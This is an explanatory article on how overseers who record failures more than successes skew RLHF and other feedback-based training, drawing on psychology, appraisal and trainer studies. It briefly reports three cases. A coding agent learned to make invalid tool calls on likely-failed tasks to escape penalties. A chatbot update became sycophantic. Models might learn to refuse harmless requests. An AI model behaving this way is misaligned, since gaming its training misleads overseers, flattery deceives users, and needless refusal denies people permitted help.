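# Overseers who notice failures but not successes, and what that does to training

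## How an overseer's judgement becomes a training signal

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements of their past behaviour. Someone marks a chatbot's answer good or bad, or takes over a robot's controls when it goes wrong, and a training procedure uses those judgements to change the system. The person or automated monitor making the judgements is the overseer. Overseers seldom comment on everything they see. Oversight is failure-focused when they record failures more reliably than successes, or give failures more weight. The system then trains on a skewed record of its own work. Researchers disagree about how common this is and how much it matters.

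### Policy, reward and reward model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system follows a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model and its actions are the texts it produces. Each action earns a reward, which is a number, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The policy acts with some randomness, and training makes the actions that bring high reward more likely and the others less likely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a similar account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them on several signals (correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like them), and an update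 makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The choice of signals and their relative weights both shape the model's behaviour.

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a well-tidied kitchen. Asking a person to score every action is also impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that training would have to wait for each score and that people find it hard to give numbers consistently. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which puts a reward model between the overseer and the policy being trained. The reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements to predict how people would rate an output, and it can then score as many outputs as training requires. Each round of RLHF involves choosing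 some of the policy's behaviour to ask people about, collecting their answers, retraining the reward model, and training the policy against it. The next round uses the updated policy's behaviour.

In RLHF, the policy trains on the reward model's extrapolation from the overseers' judgements, not on the judgements themselves. If the overseers share a habit in how they judge, the reward model will tend to learn it and apply it to outputs no person has seen.

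The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the current policy is expected to achieve. If a chatbot's answers earn 0.6 on average, an answer worth 0.5 has a positive reward but an advantage of −0.1, and an algorithm that updates on advantage will make that answer less likely. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two early systems that interpret a trainer's feedback differently. TAMER treats "good" as an estimate of the action's absolute value, while COACH treats it as an estimate of the advantage, so "good" means "better than you usually do". Silence, when the overseer gives no feedback on a behaviour, also means different things under the two readings.

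### Kinds of feedback

The most direct kind of judgement is a rating of a single output, as when a reader gives an answer about train times two points out of five. Ratings are easy to ask for, but they have no fixed standard, so one reader may give two points to an answer that another would give four.

A preference comparison avoids that difficulty by showing a person two outputs, such as two drafts of an apology letter, and asking which is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the method is popular mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The standard model for learning from these choices, Bradley-Terry, gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%.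 Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to both letters changes nothing. Comparisons therefore rank outputs without establishing whether any of them is good, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those offered, which may all be wrong.

Live feedback comes from people as they use a product. A programmer using Cursor's editor can accept a suggested line of code by pressing Tab, or reject it by continuing to type. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, which yields far more judgements than any team of paid raters could. In a simplified version of the company's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0, so a suggestion is worth making only if its chance of being accepted is above 25%.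 Chatbot users can give feedback with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which OpenAI added as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

Interventions are common in robotics. For example, a supervisor may grab a robot arm that is swinging a plate towards a glass and steer it round. In Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, one group infers a negative reward from the fact that somebody stepped in, while another keeps the human's steering as a demonstration and ignores the fact of the intervention. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use both the timing and the content. They turn each of 876 corrections by 120 people into comparisons in which the corrected path is preferred to the robot's planned path and, under one of their hypotheses,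 each moment before the interruption is preferred to the moment after it. They also warn that the decision to step in is subjective and does not always match whether the robot was failing. An emergency stop halts the robot without showing it an alternative. Kaufmann and colleagues class such stops as a supplement to other feedback, too sparse to train a reward model alone.

These kinds of feedback differ in who starts the exchange, which may be the most important difference for this subject. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. When a household robot asks its owner to rate its last job from one to five, the system chooses what the owner judges, so good jobs get rated as well as bad ones. When the owner calls out "stop, use the vacuum cleaner first",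 the owner has chosen what to judge. Metz and colleagues observe that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably signals a strong reaction, positive or negative, and that a learner may have grounds to treat silence as agreement. Interventions are an extreme form of volunteered feedback. An owner who watches ten faultless jobs has no reason to grab the robot's arm, so those jobs add nothing to the training data unless the engineers count periods without intervention.

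### Three places where a slant can enter

Psychologists who study how supervisors rate employees have long divided the task into steps. The National Research Council, in *Pay for Performance* (1991), lists three technical abilities that a rater needs: to select and observe the important behaviours, to recall and record them, and to interpret what they contributed to the job. Alan Colquitt, Kevin Murphy and Rob Ollander-Krane described similar steps at a 2015 conference debate, which Pulakos introduces in *Background to the Debate*. In their account, a supervisor watches someone for a year, gathers what others have seen, then sifts and weighs it all to reach a judgement. An overseer of an AI system goes through these steps faster, and a bias towards failures can enter at any of them.

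The asymmetry can enter through what the overseer notices. An overseer who knows the right date will notice a wrong one in a summary but not notice forty correct ones. This can happen without any grudge against the system, and the overseer may correctly judge everything they do notice.

A second overseer might notice both but weigh them unequally, taking off two points for the wrong date and adding one for explaining a difficult passage well. Sometimes the overseer does this because they misjudge how much the error matters. Unequal weighting can also be deliberate and right, since a wrong dose in medical advice may well outweigh several good paragraphs.

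The feedback an overseer records can differ from their judgement. An overseer may see a success and value it, but have only a "report a problem" button. People also write things they do not believe. In interviews cited by the National Research Council, most Navy raters said they considered the consequences of a high or low rating before filling in the form, then filled it in to get the outcome they wanted. Engineers also discard information after the overseer has finished. Lambert notes that some early RLHF projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale but kept only which answer won, so the reward model received no information about how strongly raters preferred it.

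The last step can change behaviour even when nobody has misjudged anything. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a case in which failures were missing from the training data. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and the training pipeline at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not be penalised. The engineers fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

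Distinguishing the three matters because they call for different repairs. Engineers can halve the penalties if they know that overseers count failures double. But changing the existing entries can't recover successes that nobody wrote down, and afterwards anyone can at best estimate how many are missing.

### A record of 100 answers

Let f be the probability that the overseer records a given failure, and s the probability that the overseer records a given success. These are the noticing rates, although they depend on recording as well as noticing. A success that the overseer saw but did not write down lowers s as much as one the overseer never saw. How heavily a recorded item counts is a separate quantity.

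Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. The overseer records 90% of the failures (f = 0.9) and 10% of the successes (s = 0.1), and never mistakes a good answer for a bad one. On average, the result looks like this:

| | Good | Bad | Total | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Recorded | 8 | 18 | 26 | 31% |
| Silence | 72 | 2 | 74 | 97% |

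Anyone who treats the record as representative will conclude that the chatbot succeeds 31% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Every entry is correct, so the error comes entirely from which answers were recorded.

In general, if p is the true success rate and the overseer records a share s of successes and f of failures, the apparent success rate is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). The true odds of a good answer here are 80 to 20, or 4. Selective recording multiplies them by s/f, here 1/9, which gives 4/9, or 8 to 18. The distortion depends on the ratio of the two recording rates, so sparse feedback does not by itself bias the average. An overseer who recorded a tenth of the answers of each kind would have 8 successes and 2 failures on file, and the apparent rate would still be 80%. If the overseer records successes more often than failures, the apparent rate is too high. With s = 0.9 and f =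 0.3, the record would hold 72 successes and 6 failures, and the chatbot would appear to succeed 92% of the time.

The overseer may also weight failures more heavily than successes. If each success scores +1 and each failure −1, the full set of 100 answers totals +60 and the record totals −10. If failures count double, the totals fall to +40 and −28. In this example, missing successes lowers the total much more than doubling the penalty does. Other numbers could give a different result, and the example also simplifies practice by assuming that every good answer is equally likely to be noticed.

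### Four views of the problem

There are four main views on whether overseers lean towards failure and whether it matters. The first is that they do, because bad information tends to weigh more in a judgement than equally strong good information (the negativity effect). The second is that raters are more often lenient and score performance higher than it deserves, in which case the usual record errs in the chatbot's favour. The third accepts that overseers say little about success but holds that nothing is lost if the learner interprets their silence correctly. In the example, 72 of the 74 answers that drew no comment were good, so a learner that knew the overseer's habits could take silence as approval. The fourth is that penalties are the more useful half of training, so a record made up mostly of failures may contain most of what the system needs. The first two views disagree about which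 way raters lean, and the answer may differ between a factory floor and a team rating chatbot replies. The other two depend more on whether a system that avoids the failures its overseers notice ends up behaving well, or only ends up giving them little to notice. This matters especially for language models, because a chatbot can nearly always avoid a bad answer by abstaining, which means refusing the request or saying "I don't know", and it may learn to refuse harmless requests. People who think the slant is real and harmful disagree about whether to correct it by making overseers record successes, which takes their time, or by estimating the missing successes afterwards, which requires somebody to know f and s.

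## The view that overseers weigh failures more than successes

People who expect overseers to weigh failures more than successes draw mainly on the large psychology literature on the negativity effect. Two reviews of it appeared in 2001. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues gathered findings on everyday moods, marriages, learning and first impressions, and argued that a bad event has a larger or longer-lasting effect than a good event of the same kind. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman independently reached a similar conclusion and sorted the effect into distinct forms.

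Money allows the cleanest comparisons, because a gain and a loss can be exactly the same size. People report more distress at losing $50 than pleasure at gaining it. Diary studies are also useful because they cover ordinary events as well as dramatic ones. In one that Baumeister and colleagues describe, a bad day was followed by lower well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. A well-known comparison of lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents provides weaker evidence. About a year after the event, the winners were no happier than other people, and the paralysed people were less happy, but Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can show that winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad.

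Rozin and Royzman distinguish two forms of negativity bias. In negative potency, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, so losing $100 might feel as bad as winning $150 feels good. In negativity dominance, a mixture seems worse than the sum of its parts, even after each part is given its full subjective weight. If the same person lost $100 and won $150 in one day, the two feelings should cancel, but under negativity dominance the person would still end the day unhappy. They consider dominance the more robust of the two. Their opening example is a cockroach that ruins a good meal by touching it, whereas no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetizing by touching it.

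In ratings of a chatbot's summaries, potency means that errors count more than equally important successes. Engineers can correct for this if they know the ratio. Under dominance, one wrong date also makes the reader think less of the accurate parts. Reweighting separate entries wouldn't fix this, because the reader has already combined the errors and the accurate parts into a single overall score.

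### Why bad information might count for more

The main explanation in both reviews is evolutionary. Selection would favour paying more attention to threats than to opportunities, because ignoring a predator is more likely to kill an animal than missing a meal is. Rozin and Royzman add that threats often develop quickly, call for a wider choice of responses (fight, freeze, flee), and can spread, as germs do. These explanations are plausible but hard to test, and Baumeister and colleagues call part of their argument speculative.

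Two of their other suggestions fit an overseer's job more closely. One is that bad outcomes, unlike good ones, signal a need to change something. Much of an overseer's job is finding what to change. The other is that many systems fail if any one part fails. A person dies when their heart stops, even if their lungs are healthy, and a program with one fatal bug may not run.

Another explanation is that bad acts are more informative. Most people behave decently most of the time, so a theft reveals more about someone's character than an ordinary act of honesty does. This complicates the view, because the reasoning reverses when people judge ability. Rozin and Royzman note that research on impressions finds a positive bias there, which makes sense if outstanding feats are rarer than ordinary failures. Someone who solves a very hard problem once has shown that they can do it, even if they failed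 ten other times. An overseer might therefore give successes more weight when judging whether a system can do a task, and failures more weight when judging whether it is safe to leave unsupervised.

### How general and how large the effect is

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* makes a sweeping claim, but Baumeister and colleagues did not search the literature systematically. They emailed a society of social psychologists, used the roughly 100 replies as a starting point, and acknowledged giving more weight to agreement across many areas than to the strength of the evidence in any one. The literature was also slanted toward negative subjects, which received 69% of the coverage in a count they cite of more than 17,000 psychology articles. They suggest that early researchers, working with poor measures, studied bad events because the effects were easier to detect. That could be right, but the slant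 also left fewer studies in which an exception might have turned up.

In the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the review's authors said that several researchers had told him since 2001 that they hoped to find a case where good outweighs bad, all else being equal, but that no one had found one. All else is seldom equal outside a laboratory, for example in elections. Rozin and Royzman cite a finding that an American president's party loses votes in economic downturns but gains almost none in upturns. However, Owen (2008) points out in *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change* that surveys of individual voters tend to find no such asymmetry.

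There is also a great deal of evidence for positive bias, enough to fill the book *The Pollyanna Principle*. For example, people use positive words more often than negative ones in every language that researchers have checked. Rozin and Royzman favour an explanation, proposed by other psychologists, that reconciles the two biases: good events are so common that people assume the good by default and stay alert for the bad. If that describes overseers, both biases would lead them to record failures more often than successes, because an overseer who expects a good answer has little reason to remark on one.

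Estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. The business site SmartCompany describes a study that gave more than 1,200 online participants lists of good and bad facts about a fictional man. They felt more torn about him when the list had seven good facts and five bad ones than when it had six of each, which implies that a bad fact counted for about 1.4 good ones. Baumeister and colleagues cite advice that a marriage needs at least five good interactions for every bad one. In a survey that Rozin and Royzman helped run, a few hundred students were asked how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time at personal risk, to be forgiven for one killing. The median answer was 25.

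Individuals also differ in how heavily they weigh negatives against positives. Fazio, Pietri and colleagues (2015) treat this weighting as a stable personal trait, and found in experiments that they could recalibrate it. So there is no standard multiplier that an engineer could apply to a team of raters, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### Managers and mixed records

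Performance evaluation resembles AI oversight more than lotteries or murder do. In *Further Evidence on the Negativity Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Petersen, Kaplan and Samuels (2017) asked people to compare two managers whose results had the same total. One had beaten every target, and the other had missed as many targets as they had beaten. For instance, if one manager beat four targets by 2.5 points each, and the other beat two by 10 and missed two by 5, both would finish 10 points ahead.

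The researchers assigned each participant to play the supervisor, the manager with the mixed record or the manager with the uniformly good one. The negativity bias appeared in all three roles, even among people playing the manager with the mixed record, who had every reason to excuse the misses, so it is hard to attribute the bias to a boss's hostility or self-interest. The strength of the bias did vary by role. When the missed targets were less important, the mixed managers' relative ratings resembled the supervisors'. When the missed targets were more important, the mixed managers' ratings diverged from the supervisors', and the other managers' ratings matched them. Since every participant had the full set of results, the experiment tests how people weigh failures, but not whether they would have noticed the successes unprompted.

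How heavily overseers weigh failures against successes can depend on the question they have to answer. *Image Theory and the Appraisal of Employee Performance* (Pesta, Kass and Dunegan, 2005) reports three experiments, with over 400 participants, about a bookshop employee who had done various good and bad things. When participants rated the employee's performance, both kinds of behaviour counted, and the ratings changed linearly with the number of each. When participants decided whether to promote the same employee, they initially looked only at the bad behaviour. They were screening, which means rejecting a candidate with too many faults, regardless of merits.

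The evidence is mixed on whether preference comparisons would protect an AI system from this bias. Screening stopped when the experimenters introduced a contrast between employees, and it returned when they told participants not to compare. But *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (Huber and colleagues, 2001) found that choosing between options produced more negativity than rating them, possibly because people threw out any option that had the worst score on some attribute. Its participants expressed preferences on someone else's behalf, as a paid rater does when following a company's guidelines. Matching, in which a person adjusts one feature until two options are equally good, was the least biased method, although people gave far too much weight to the feature they were adjusting. Participants also took longest with matching and found it hardest.

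Even the wording of a fact affects how raters judge it. El-Awady, describing research on appraisal at Singapore Management University, gives the example that raters judge 97% attendance more favourably than 3% absence, although the two are equivalent. A form that asks an overseer to list problems similarly presents the system's work in terms of its failures.

Giving a bad sign extra weight can be justified. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, studied how clinicians use a personality questionnaire to tell psychosis from neurosis. Their judgements departed from a simple model that adds up the scores on the questionnaire's scales with fixed weights, so that a low score on one scale always offsets a high score on another by the same amount. Ganzach identified the nonlinear rules behind the clinicians' accuracy and showed that these rules also helped to predict the actual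 diagnosis. One alarming symptom can deserve more weight than an average would give it. The same may be true of one alarming action by an AI agent, so we can't call an overseer biased without knowing how well that action predicts future trouble.

Managers don't agree on the right weights either. In *The Relative Importance of Task, Citizenship, and Counterproductive Performance*, Rotundo and Sackett had managers in five jobs rate imaginary employees, whose profiles described how well they did their tasks, how much they helped others and how much harm they did. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much weight each manager gave to each of the three, and the weights varied between managers. If the same holds for people who rate AI systems, a reward model trained on their pooled judgements would learn a blend of their weights that no single rater uses.

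### Looking for faults and passing them on

The studies so far concern how people weigh facts they already have, but expecting to evaluate something may also affect what they notice. In field and laboratory studies, *In Search of Negative Customer Feedback* compared customers who knew in advance that they would be asked for an evaluation with customers who didn't. Those who knew gave less favourable evaluations and were less willing to buy or recommend the service, whether the service was good or bad, and even when the researchers told them to consider both positive and negative aspects. People who rate AI outputs for a living always know they will have to evaluate them, so they might rate the same answer lower than a user who presses a feedback button on impulse.

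Reports can become even more negative when they are retold. Across four studies in *Negativity in secondhand impressions*, Ames and Kammrath found that people who learned about someone secondhand often had a worse impression than the original one. Ames and Kammrath expected this to hold for good first impressions as well as bad, whereas earlier work had found that good impressions improve secondhand and bad ones get worse. They attribute the effect to people passing on a disproportionate share of the negative information. Something similar could happen when a rater summarises a long session for an engineer who never saw it.

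All of these experiments isolate a difference in the weight or attention given to failures and successes, but that difference does not determine the final mark. A manager can count failures double and still be generous overall. *Optimistic and Positivity Biases in Employee Ratings* (2015) found that remembered performance was rated above actual performance for 164 players at a German football academy.

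### Praise and correction in classrooms

Teachers offer a different kind of evidence because observers can count what they say. School administrators did this in Greek classrooms for *Teachers and school administrators’ experiences with professional development feedback*. On average, teachers praised pupils' behaviour about once for every seven times they corrected it. The usual recommendation is three praises to one correction in ordinary classes and five to one in special education, so a teacher who made seven corrections would need 21 praises to meet the lower target.

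A count like this doesn't give a noticing rate by itself, because comparing s with f also requires knowing how often the children behaved well or badly. Observers usually count the teacher's acts. For example, in *Effect of transporting an evidence-based, violence prevention intervention to Jamaican preschools*, they watched for eighteen five-minute periods in a school day and recorded praise and incentives separately from critical comments and warnings.

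The Greek ratio is lopsided enough to allow a rough calculation. If good and bad behaviour were equally common, a ratio of one to seven would mean that a teacher was seven times as likely to respond to a given piece of bad behaviour. If pupils behaved well nine times out of ten, the figure would be 63 times. For the teachers to be even-handed, bad behaviour would have to be seven times as common as good, which seems unlikely in most classrooms. (The calculation treats behaviour as a series of separate acts, which is artificial. Nobody can say how many good acts there are in ten minutes of quiet reading.)

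This is probably the best evidence that people who record behaviour as part of their ordinary work leave out successes. One innocent explanation is that a correction stops a disruption that is happening now, while praise for sitting quietly can wait. The teachers themselves said they needed more training in classroom management, so habit and skill may matter as much as any deep bias. The ratio also covers only conduct, not schoolwork, and a teacher who ignores good conduct may not ignore good answers. The nearest equivalent to these teachers in AI is the person who intervenes when a robot or a coding agent goes wrong.

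### How luck teaches overseers to criticise

Overseers may also conclude from experience that criticism works and praise doesn't, even where this is false. The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one whenever luck played a part. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* illustrates this with a simulation of 25 people who each guess the outcome of 12 coin flips. Most get between five and eight right, but one gets ten. The best forecast for that person's next attempt is still six, because they have no special skill at guessing.

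Suppose a system's ability never changes, and luck alone determines whether it scores 30, 50 or 70 on each task, with equal probability. The overseer criticises every 30 and praises every 70. Whatever the overseer says, the next score averages 50. After criticism, the score rises two times out of three and otherwise stays at 30. After praise, it falls two times out of three and otherwise stays at 70. The overseer sees what looks like overwhelming evidence that criticism works, even though luck causes every change in the score.

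The illusion can persist even when the opposite is true. The last column below shows a hypothetical case in which praise raises the next score by 5 points and criticism lowers it by 5.

| Score | Overseer's response | Average next score if feedback does nothing | Average next score if praise helps and criticism harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Criticism | 50 | 45 |
| 70 | Praise | 50 | 55 |

The harmful criticism still precedes an average gain of 15 points, and the helpful praise precedes an average loss of 15. An overseer who stayed silent after some of the low scores, chosen at random, could discover that the criticism does harm. The next scores would average 50 after silence and 45 after criticism. Few overseers do this, since it means deliberately leaving some failures uncriticized.

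Scores are rarely pure luck. If r is the correlation between one score and the next, and the average is 50, the expected score after a result of x is 50 + r(x − 50). With r at 0.6, a 30 is followed on average by a 38. The false lesson gets weaker as performance becomes more consistent, and disappears only when r reaches 1.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman encountered this illusion while teaching Israeli flight instructors. In *Quotation* (2012), an extract from his Nobel autobiography, he recalls telling them that praise works better than punishment for teaching a skill. A senior instructor objected that cadets he praised for a clean manoeuvre usually did worse on the next try, while cadets he screamed at usually did better. The instructor's observations were accurate, but his conclusion that punishment works better was unfounded. To show this, Kahneman had each participant toss two coins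 at a target behind their back, with no feedback. Most of those who did best on the first toss did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst did better. He concluded that people are "statistically punished for rewarding others and rewarded for punishing them". Amos Tversky and Kahneman had already argued in a 1974 article, in a passage reprinted in Decision Science News' *Wily regression to the mean*, that performance would have moved back towards the average even if the instructors had not responded. The story is now a standard warning, and Linder (2016), in *Moving the mean with feedback*, applies it to programmes that give doctors feedback on their work.

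Paul Schaffner tested whether people generally draw the instructor's conclusion in *Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment* (1985). Participants in his simulation tried to get an imaginary schoolboy to arrive on time. Each day a computer displayed the boy's arrival time, and they could praise him, reprimand him or say nothing. The arrival times were fixed in advance, so their responses had no effect. Most participants nevertheless concluded that reprimands had worked better than praise.

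In *Punishment Without Cause*, Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001) tested the idea in a field experiment where subordinates' performance was entirely random. If regression alone taught leaders to punish, all of them should have changed in the same way. The results only partly supported this. Leaders who believed their subordinates had high ability increasingly punished them, and left rewards about the same. Leaders who believed their subordinates had low ability seemed to cut rewards and leave punishments unchanged, but that pattern was not statistically significant. Leaders' prior opinions therefore affected what they learned from the same kind of random results. Leaders may see a poor result from a capable person as carelessness that punishment could correct, but the experiment does not establish this.

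Punishment may still help people learn some tasks. In *The effects of reward and punishment*, people practised bouncing a ping-pong ball for three days. On the first day, the penalised group averaged 13.9 bounces, while the rewarded and control groups each averaged 9.0. By the third day, the rewarded group averaged 32.1, the penalised group 23.0 and the controls 19.8. The groups improved at significantly different rates, but the overall difference between them was not significant. The results were different in *The effect of combining punishment and reward*, where people adjusted to a rotated view of their own movements. Punishment sped up early learning, reward alone had no effect, and the two together helped throughout. The flight instructors might have been right about flying, but they couldn't tell from what they had seen.

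Some AI overseers learn this lesson more directly than others. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a user who complains about a poor answer and asks again will often get a better one, whether or not the complaint helped. The same is true for someone training a robot by hand. Paid raters who judge unrelated outputs never see the next attempt, so they could only have picked up the habit elsewhere.

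### What happens when failures become rare

If noticing rates stay fixed, the problem shrinks as systems improve. The overseer in the earlier example (f = 0.9, s = 0.1) recorded a success rate of 31% when the true rate was 80%. If the chatbot's true rate rose to 95%, the same overseer would record 68%, which is still too low but much closer to the truth. Two lines of research give reasons to doubt that overseers would keep judging in the same way.

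In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. When the researchers made blue dots steadily rarer for some participants, those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, and when they offered them money to stay consistent. Similarly, as threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people began to judge milder cases as threatening or unethical.

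An overseer who did this would break the earlier example's assumption that nobody mistakes a good answer for a bad one. Suppose the improved chatbot gives 95 good answers and 5 bad ones, and the overseer counts 10 of the good answers as failures because they are slightly clumsy. The overseer then records 90% of the 15 answers treated as bad, or 13.5 on average, and 10% of the other 85, or 8.5, so about 39% of the recorded answers count as good. The chatbot's true success rate has risen from 80% to 95%, which cuts its failures by three quarters, but its apparent success rate has risen only from 31% to 39%.

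If an overseer's standard rises as the system improves, the record of their judgments is badly misleading as a measure of progress. It may still be reasonable as a training signal, because a developer usually wants the standard to rise with the system. The COACH method is built on the assumption that trainers judge this way, with "good" meaning good relative to the system's current behavior. The harm comes when engineers treat the overseer's standard as fixed, for instance by pooling this year's ratings with last year's.

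The other finding comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster for predictions such as how well business students would do, and paid them based on accuracy. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including visible mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Participants forgave a human forecaster's errors more readily. An overseer who reacts like this might take over from a robot sooner after one bad grasp, and each unnecessary intervention could then enter the training data as another failure.

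Both experiments predate modern chatbots, and deciding whether a dot is blue is very different from judging a page of legal advice. Dietvorst and colleagues studied trust after an error, but did not test whether people react more strongly when the error follows a long run of successes. Research on managers gives some reason to expect the opposite. El-Awady reports that managers rate employees whose performance is improving above those with a similar overall level whose performance is flat or declining, apparently because they take improvement as a sign of learning. An overseer who followed one system through several versions might give it the same credit, but one who sees only the latest version would not see any improvement.

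## The view that overseers are too lenient

Researchers who study workplace appraisals mostly worry about the opposite error, that managers who have to rate every employee tend to rate them too highly. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, traces the complaint to 1922, when a psychologist warned employers about "high markers" on their staff. Leniency has also turned up among people who train software agents.

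### Inflated appraisals at work

*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) cites a 1992 review which concluded that American firms normally rate employees at the top end of the scale. Such ratings don't prove leniency, though they look suspicious. McNeal points out that comparing the average rating with the midpoint of the scale assumes that a company's staff are average, when companies spend a lot of money trying to hire above-average people. Another test, measuring how far the ratings bunch towards the top, assumes that true performance is spread evenly around its average. The best method compares each rating with an estimate of true performance, such as the mean of several raters' scores. Using that mean can expose one lenient rater, but not leniency that all the raters share.

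Jawahar and Williams tested whether the purpose of a rating changes it. About half of the earlier research had found that it does. They pooled 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, in which researchers had varied what raters believed the ratings were for. Ratings that would decide things like pay or promotion were a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would lift an average employee to the 63rd percentile of the research or development ratings, and about 25% of employees would get a grade meant for the top 16%. The gap was larger when practising managers rated their real subordinates. Something other than performance was therefore raising the ratings used for decisions like pay and promotion, though the research or development ratings may not have been accurate either.

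Managers may be lenient because a low mark can cost someone a raise, and they then have to go on working with that person. They may also inflate marks because their staff's ratings reflect on them, because they assume other managers are doing it, or because they hope to encourage a poor performer. McNeal cites a finding that raters are more lenient when they must deliver the feedback face to face. The Navy raters' practice of working backwards from the result they wanted is consistent with these motives. But McNeal also cites a finding that raters who believed their ratings would affect important decisions were less lenient than those who thought the exercise was inconsequential. That is harder to explain by the same motives. Perhaps people who take appraisal seriously both believe in its effects and try harder to be accurate.

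Raters also differ a great deal from one another. In a study of police sergeants, patrol officers and nurses, differences in leniency between raters accounted for over a quarter of the variance in ratings. This figure would be just as high if half of the raters were too harsh, so it doesn't show that ratings are inflated, although it is sometimes used as evidence of that. It does mean that when ratings are pooled, an employee's score depends partly on who gave it.

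Few of the workplace motives apply to a person rating a chatbot. A low rating won't deny the chatbot a raise or make it unpleasant to work with, and the rater's own bonus probably doesn't depend on the chatbot's marks. If those motives fully explained inflated ratings, the inflation should disappear when the learner is software.

### People who train agents by hand

The bias towards positive feedback also appears in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), in which 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie tried out actions like picking up the flour or using the spoon on the bowl, and the trainers could respond at any time by dragging a bar up for a positive message or down for a negative one. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive, or about 2.3 rewards for every punishment. Most trainers already favoured rewards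 in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that trainers were simply responding to her improvement.

Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. This makes no sense as feedback on anything Sophie had done, so they were apparently telling her what to pick up next. The 69.8% therefore includes instructions as well as approval, and the figure for approval alone might be lower.

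Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for the rest. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or punishment may have seemed to do nothing, because this kind of learning algorithm doesn't visibly react to it. If so, Sophie's trainers had the reverse of the flight instructors' experience, since they punished her and saw her carry on as before.

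Other experiments found the same bias toward reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, re-examined data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers did this even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

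A surplus of praise is only a bias if it exceeds what the behaviour deserved, so it helps to control how often the robot succeeds. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, with equal numbers of failures and successes for each person. People pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, and averaged 1.71 positive responses for each negative one when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The difference between the faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). People could respond throughout a clip, and a failed attempt may contain several good moves, which weakens the evidence of bias. The figures also appear to be averages of each person's ratio, which exaggerates praise. If one person gives two positives per negative and another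 gives two negatives per positive, their ratios average 1.25, even though their leanings are equal and opposite.

The most informative counts come from *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015). Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats, which arrived every two seconds from one of twelve points around the screen. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. A move was correct if the dog ran towards the edge the rat was coming from, so the researchers could work out the share of correct moves and the share of incorrect moves that each trainer responded to. Those two shares are close to the noticing rates s and f. The researchers sorted sessions by whether each share was above or below one half.

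| Strategy | Response to correct moves | Response to incorrect moves | Volunteer sessions | Paid online sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly reward | Over half | Under half | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Both | Over half | Over half | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Mainly punish | Under half | Over half | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither | Under half | Under half | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

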